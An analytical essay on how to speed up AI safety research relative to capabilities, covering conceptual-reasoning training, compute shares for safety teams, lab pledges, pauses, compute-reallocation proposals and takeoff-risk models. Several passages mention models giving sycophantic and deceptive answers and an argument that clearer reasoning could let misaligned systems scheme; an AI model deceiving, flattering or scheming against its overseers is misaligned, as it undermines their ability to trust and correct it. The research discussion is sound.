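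Supporters reply that the effects of most training do not spread so widely. They compare philosophy to Ainu, a language with very few speakers. A team could greatly improve a model's Ainu, enabling it to debate ethics in that language, without making it much better at debating ethics in English. They also report that earlier Claude models, though competent at ordinary mathematics, sometimes made absurd mistakes in decision theory, such as relying on 0 being greater than 1. This shows that mathematical skill did not fully carry over to philosophy. But critics worry about transfer in the opposite direction, from philosophy to AI research, and the example provides no evidence on that.

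Supporters' other main argument is that companies already work so hard on AI research skills that a small outside team can add almost nothing. In MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page for research fellowship applicants, Oesterheld accepts that many of the skills needed for safety also cause AI risk. The project therefore looks for skills that ordinary training neglects or makes worse, for example by teaching models to flatter users.

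Critics see a contradiction here. If conceptual reasoning is easy to improve and also important for capabilities, companies cannot already have made all the easy improvements. Supporters can avoid this contradiction only if the two skills overlap little, so the argument about companies' efforts depends on the argument about transfer.

Ordinary progress in models also weakens the case for the project, because it may produce much of the skill anyway. Special training would then mostly bring the skill forward by some months. Index scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, as companies released more capable models, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA scores to start reaching their ceiling within about a year. However, the skill seems partly separate from general capability. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks but scored lower than Opus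 5 on this index.

Some transfer to capabilities research would be acceptable. Suppose half of the remaining safety work is conceptual, and better reasoning makes that half 1.5 times as fast. Total safety output rises by 25%, so faster capabilities research would cancel the gain only if it shortened the time left by a factor of 1.25. Philosophy training seems unlikely to have that large an effect unless someone finds a general method for training models on tasks without clear answers, which companies could apply to anything from research planning to business strategy. A collection of well-judged philosophical arguments carries much less of this risk.

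The calculation assumes that people can trust the faster conceptual work. Critics think trust is the bottleneck, because models still give sycophantic and sometimes deceptive answers, and conceptual answers are hard to check. They would rather work on these problems directly. Supporters answer that current models are trustworthy enough to be useful, and that newer models already help more with empirical alignment research than earlier ones did. This improvement is better evidence about experiments, where people can check the results, than about philosophy.

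williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, raises a different danger. On this view, today's AI systems are already somewhat misaligned, and their poor conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming. A system that thinks more clearly about its own goals and situation might start to pursue those goals coherently. If this happened while it was still fairly weak at other tasks, people would also lose some of the safe help they could otherwise have got from it. The supporters had considered scheming a much more important drawback than faster AI progress, but they expect the benefit to safety to be larger.

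This disagreement matters more than the one about transfer. Supporters can argue that companies would improve AI research skills anyway, but that argument doesn't apply to skills that ordinary training neglects. The more neglected conceptual reasoning is, the more a small team can affect when models acquire it, and the more responsible the team is for any scheming that results. williawa has not shown that weak reasoning keeps current models from scheming, and supporters have not shown that the gain for safety outweighs the risk.

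An experiment could test both claims about side effects. WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* proposes measuring dangerous kinds of reasoning alongside the desired ones. This would include checking, for example, whether a model that becomes more consistent about probabilities also becomes more willing or able to deceive. Researchers could train some copies of a model on conceptual arguments and others on unrelated material, then compare them on alignment theory, AI research tasks and tests for scheming. The experiment would need to include fairly capable models, because a small model may be unable to scheme whatever it learns.

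## Who receives the gain

A productivity gain can be equally useful to every researcher and still favour capabilities, because companies decide where the extra compute, staff and models go. Suppose a company has 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and cheaper chips let it run 11,000 more AI agents. If it divides them evenly, every researcher gets ten. If it gives the safety team only 300, each safety researcher gets three and each capabilities researcher gets almost eleven.

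A gain in labour can also change how a company divides its compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more experiment compute to test their extra ideas. The argument uses a production function in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Quadrupling labour alone makes progress 2.1 times as fast, but quadrupling both labour and compute makes it four times as fast. After allowing for this, Tadepalli credits AI itself with less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, while METR's estimate is 80%.

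The extra compute can reverse the effect on safety. With a labour share of 0.8, quadrupling labour makes safety research three times as fast. If the deadline moves in proportion to the speed of capabilities research, safety researchers finish about 40% more work before it than they would have without the productivity gain, provided nobody gets more compute. They finish about a quarter less than they would have without the gain if the company also quadruples its capabilities teams' compute and gives the safety team no extra.

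### Current shares of compute and staff

Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI took about 12%. Anthropic released the estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and expects such numbers to change if companies agree to slow down. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the 6% relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

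Gan also cites the registration statement for Anthropic's stock market listing, which implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. If the other 73% all went to research and development, safety's 6% of that would be a little over 4% of the company's compute spending. The true share may be lower, since the 73% also includes free users and other internal uses.

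Publications give a rough idea of how researchers divide their time. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify the titles of each company's research outputs as safety, capabilities or other. The results are hard to compare across companies, because Google DeepMind's outputs come from an index of papers and those of OpenAI and Anthropic from their websites. According to the analysis, DeepMind's safety share is closer to the true share of researcher time. Even a complete list of papers would probably overstate safety's share of staff, since leading companies publish safety findings more readily than capabilities findings.

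### The record of pledges

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It created a "Superalignment" team, which it dissolved in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

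Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, safety's share of its compute would have shrunk, because the pledge covered a fixed amount. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so a fifth of the earlier total was 1.2% of the later one. OpenAI may have counted chips it had ordered but not received, which would make that share somewhat larger.

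Pledging a share of current compute would avoid this problem. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers similarly called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, has no such requirement. As Gan notes, it commits them to monitor their models and accept independent audits but reserves no compute for safety research.

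### Access to the best models

A company's own staff may be getting a longer head start with new models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026. The pause may prevent misuse, but independent safety researchers who rely on public access also have to wait.

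How much outsiders lose by waiting for access depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the labour uplift from the best model doubles every six months, and outsiders get each model three months after staff do. Outsiders then always have about 71% of the uplift that staff have. With a labour share of 0.8, their output is about 24% lower than it would be with immediate access. Leading capabilities teams avoid this loss because they work inside the companies, as do the companies' own safety teams.

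Some outsiders are getting much better access. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators from other organisations, who have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic wants them to verify its safety practices and report incidents. This should improve oversight of the company, but it does not give the wider field a model to experiment on.

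### A model of how to divide the compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where a company should get the compute for more safety research. Gan models a "takeoff period", which begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, half of the company's compute goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The takeoff then lasts 18 months, and people have a 75% chance of permanently losing control over AI.

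Total compute, K, doubles every six months. If x is the share of compute that capabilities research gets, the pace of capabilities progress is

φ × √(x × K),

where φ becomes ten times as large over the takeoff because better models do better research. Halving x slows progress to about 71% of its previous pace at a given level of compute and capability. The takeoff then lasts 22.1 months instead of 18, because by the later stages the company has more compute.

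Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. With a share s of compute, it adds

0.086 × (1/2 + 1/2 × √(s / 0.05))

to S each month. Half of the learning at full speed therefore needs no dedicated compute, since a company also learns from studying the models it has deployed. Quadrupling s from 5% to 20% makes learning 1.5 times as fast.

Safety knowledge, S, multiplies all later danger by e^(−S), so anything researchers learn early protects every later model. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at each later level of capability to 36% of what it would otherwise be. Part of the danger builds up with each month that a model of a given capability is in use, and the rest with each increase in capability. Slowing capability growth gives safety researchers more time before each new level, but also lengthens the exposure at the current one.

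If customers give up compute, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If capabilities research gives it up, they arrive later. Gan limits the value of the services that customers may lose to 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff, and looks for the division that lowers risk most:

| Division of compute | Capabilities | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
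| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, most safety work early | 50% | Over a third at first, later 5% | The rest | 51.0% |
| Capabilities research pays, constant shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

The last row assumes that customers can never use more than 45% of the compute, so they lose little if the takeoff ends later. If they could use the chips freed from capabilities research after the takeoff, a delay would also postpone this large increase in service, and taking compute from customers during the takeoff would do less harm than delaying its end. If the customer share after the takeoff is above 63.5%, the compute for extra safety research should come only from customers, and if it is lower, some should come from capabilities research too.

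Each further chip taken from customers removes more value than the last. Once they give up more than about 30% of the value of their services, taking chips from capabilities research sacrifices less value, however much compute they could use later. The same is true if capabilities research starts with more than 64% of the compute. Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts that the company should fund extra safety research by slowing its capabilities work. But those accounts do not separate compute for free users from compute for research, so the company's research share could still be below 64%.

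### Assumptions behind the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75% to 40%, matching another of the group's judgements. If the starting risk is 25% instead, moving customers' compute to early safety research reduces it to about 14%, and the dividing line stays at 63.5%. The choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from capabilities research is therefore more robust than the risk estimates, but it still depends heavily on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. Under one plausible alternative assumption about this, the line falls to 43%. Under another it rises above 100%, which means the compute should always come from capabilities research.

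The model also assumes that a general boost helps capabilities more than safety. Growing compute and better models speed up capabilities research, whereas safety learning depends only on safety's share of the compute and becomes no more productive as models improve. A boost that halved the takeoff to nine months would therefore halve the safety knowledge at its end, leaving the remaining danger at 46% of the unprotected level instead of 21%. If Gan had let AI speed up safety research tenfold as well, much of this difference could have disappeared.

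Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), considers a government that wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying any capability by more than a year, but does not know how productive safety research is. In the scenario, the final model without any safety knowledge would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. This takes at least 17 months at the assumed productivity, even with all compute going to safety. Development may last at most 30 months, so the government cannot meet both goals if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

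One policy comes close to this minimum. The company first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows the original development path. After a year, compute has quadrupled, so capabilities research needs only an eighth of the total, instead of half, to go as fast as originally planned. The safety research productivity this policy requires is at most 21% above the theoretical minimum. At that level, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, including everything in the first two years. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces this kind of risk.

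Spillovers are also a problem for a fixed rule. Gan's allocation paper tests constant shares of compute under 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten where safety work does not advance capabilities, fixing the shares in advance raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with choosing them later. The difference is much larger when safety work does advance capabilities, because these spillovers change how much each division of compute costs customers.

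### Whether institutions are the bottleneck

Sending more compute and better models to safety teams helps only if the organisation can use them. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues that automated alignment research depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers hold it back more than a lack of intelligence does. It criticises the idea that alignment research is limited mainly by AI capability and will therefore speed up as AI becomes more dangerous. Some forecasters infer from this idea that most alignment work will happen during a critical period of 6–12 months.

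In recent years, OpenAI's alignment team reportedly could not get the chips it had been promised, and Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it divides its compute. A more intelligent model would not have solved either problem. If it takes two years to recruit reviewers, set up secure access and agree on who may stop a release, a company that waits until the critical period to start will still be doing this work when the period ends.

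The best evidence for the opposite view comes from Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers, though this was not a reply to the paper. Chen and colleagues found that small groups of agents made large improvements on ten measurable alignment failures, at low cost and without an experienced researcher directing them. More capable models would probably do better still. But Anthropic supplied the chips, the monitoring and an unreleased version of its own model. People also chose the benchmarks and, Chen and colleagues add, will have to revise them for each model as the tasks become too easy. The objection is therefore strongest where researchers still have to decide what to measure, or where a company has to act on a result it dislikes.

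### Giving safety teams a head start

A company can make a general productivity gain favour safety by letting its safety researchers use each new model first. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, which the company calls an experiment. If safety teams can use the model during those two weeks, they get a small advantage.

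Suppose a new model arrives every 90 days and makes all researchers who use it 20% faster than the previous model did. If a capabilities team waits 14 days to use each new model and a safety team does not wait, the safety team's output rises by about 3% relative to the capabilities team's. With a 75-day wait, the relative gain is about 16%. This calculation leaves out that a slower capabilities team also takes longer to build the next model, so the delays add up.

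*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of this larger effect. A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that began in January 2027, the estimated delays would be about two months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work. These are all medians of very wide distributions, and the estimates for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement. A rule that covered only major new models would let companies use many smaller updates without waiting.

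### Reserving compute

The AI Futures Project prefers limits on compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors check the figures, and that companies then move compute away from capabilities research. In their illustrative example, capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% of compute, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%.

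In the production function, with labour shares of 0.8 for safety and 0.3 for capabilities, 2.75 times the compute raises safety output by only about 22% if safety teams use it for experiments. Capabilities research slows to about 43% of its earlier pace, so a dangerous capability takes about 2.3 times as long to arrive if the deadline moves in proportion. Safety researchers would finish almost three times as much work by then, mostly because they would have more time. If they used the extra compute to run agents instead, their own output would also rise substantially.

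Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

Companies would again have a motive to relabel capabilities work. In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that their basic auditing method would not withstand this pressure, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, auditors could easily tell whether capabilities research had fallen from 64% to 19%, but not whether a company had kept a promise to raise safety research from 4% to 7%.

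### Delaying a training run

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety. Anthropic plans to use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that someone could steal to copy the model. It may wait longer if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

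The AI Futures Project estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the delay is slightly longer, but still much shorter than six weeks, because the company's other research continues. Researchers can keep improving algorithms while they wait, so the run may start with better ones. A few extra days hardly change how much safety work is finished before a given level of capability, so any benefit has to come from what Anthropic does with the six weeks.

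There is little evidence on who receives the gain. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reads Amodei's essay as saying that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If they stay there, the move could matter more than the pause. Another commenter asks whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would now use the compute for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. In that case, capabilities research would receive most of the freed compute.

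### Competitors

Companies that restrain themselves risk losing their lead. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese developers is seldom more than six to twelve months. If a less careful competitor takes the lead, dangerous capabilities may arrive almost as soon, after less safety work.

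Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models competition between three companies. They get through the takeoff in 18 months if they race, and a common limit on their capabilities research would stretch it to 69 months. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Requiring every company to reserve 25% of its compute for safety does not remove the incentive to race either, and it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under the common limit. These figures assume the same starting risk as before, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would choose to put half of their compute into capabilities research.

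Amodei hopes competitors will copy good practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". He says some recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that other companies become more interested in the practice once recruits tell them this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic, by competing for the lead, also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that it could set an example from second place. Lifland doubts that a slowdown in one country is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

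If the company takes compute for safety research from customers, it avoids part of this problem because it still develops its own capabilities on schedule. But it gives up revenue, which could leave it with less money for chips. Gan's allocation model leaves out this effect because total compute in the model grows at the same rate whatever the company does.
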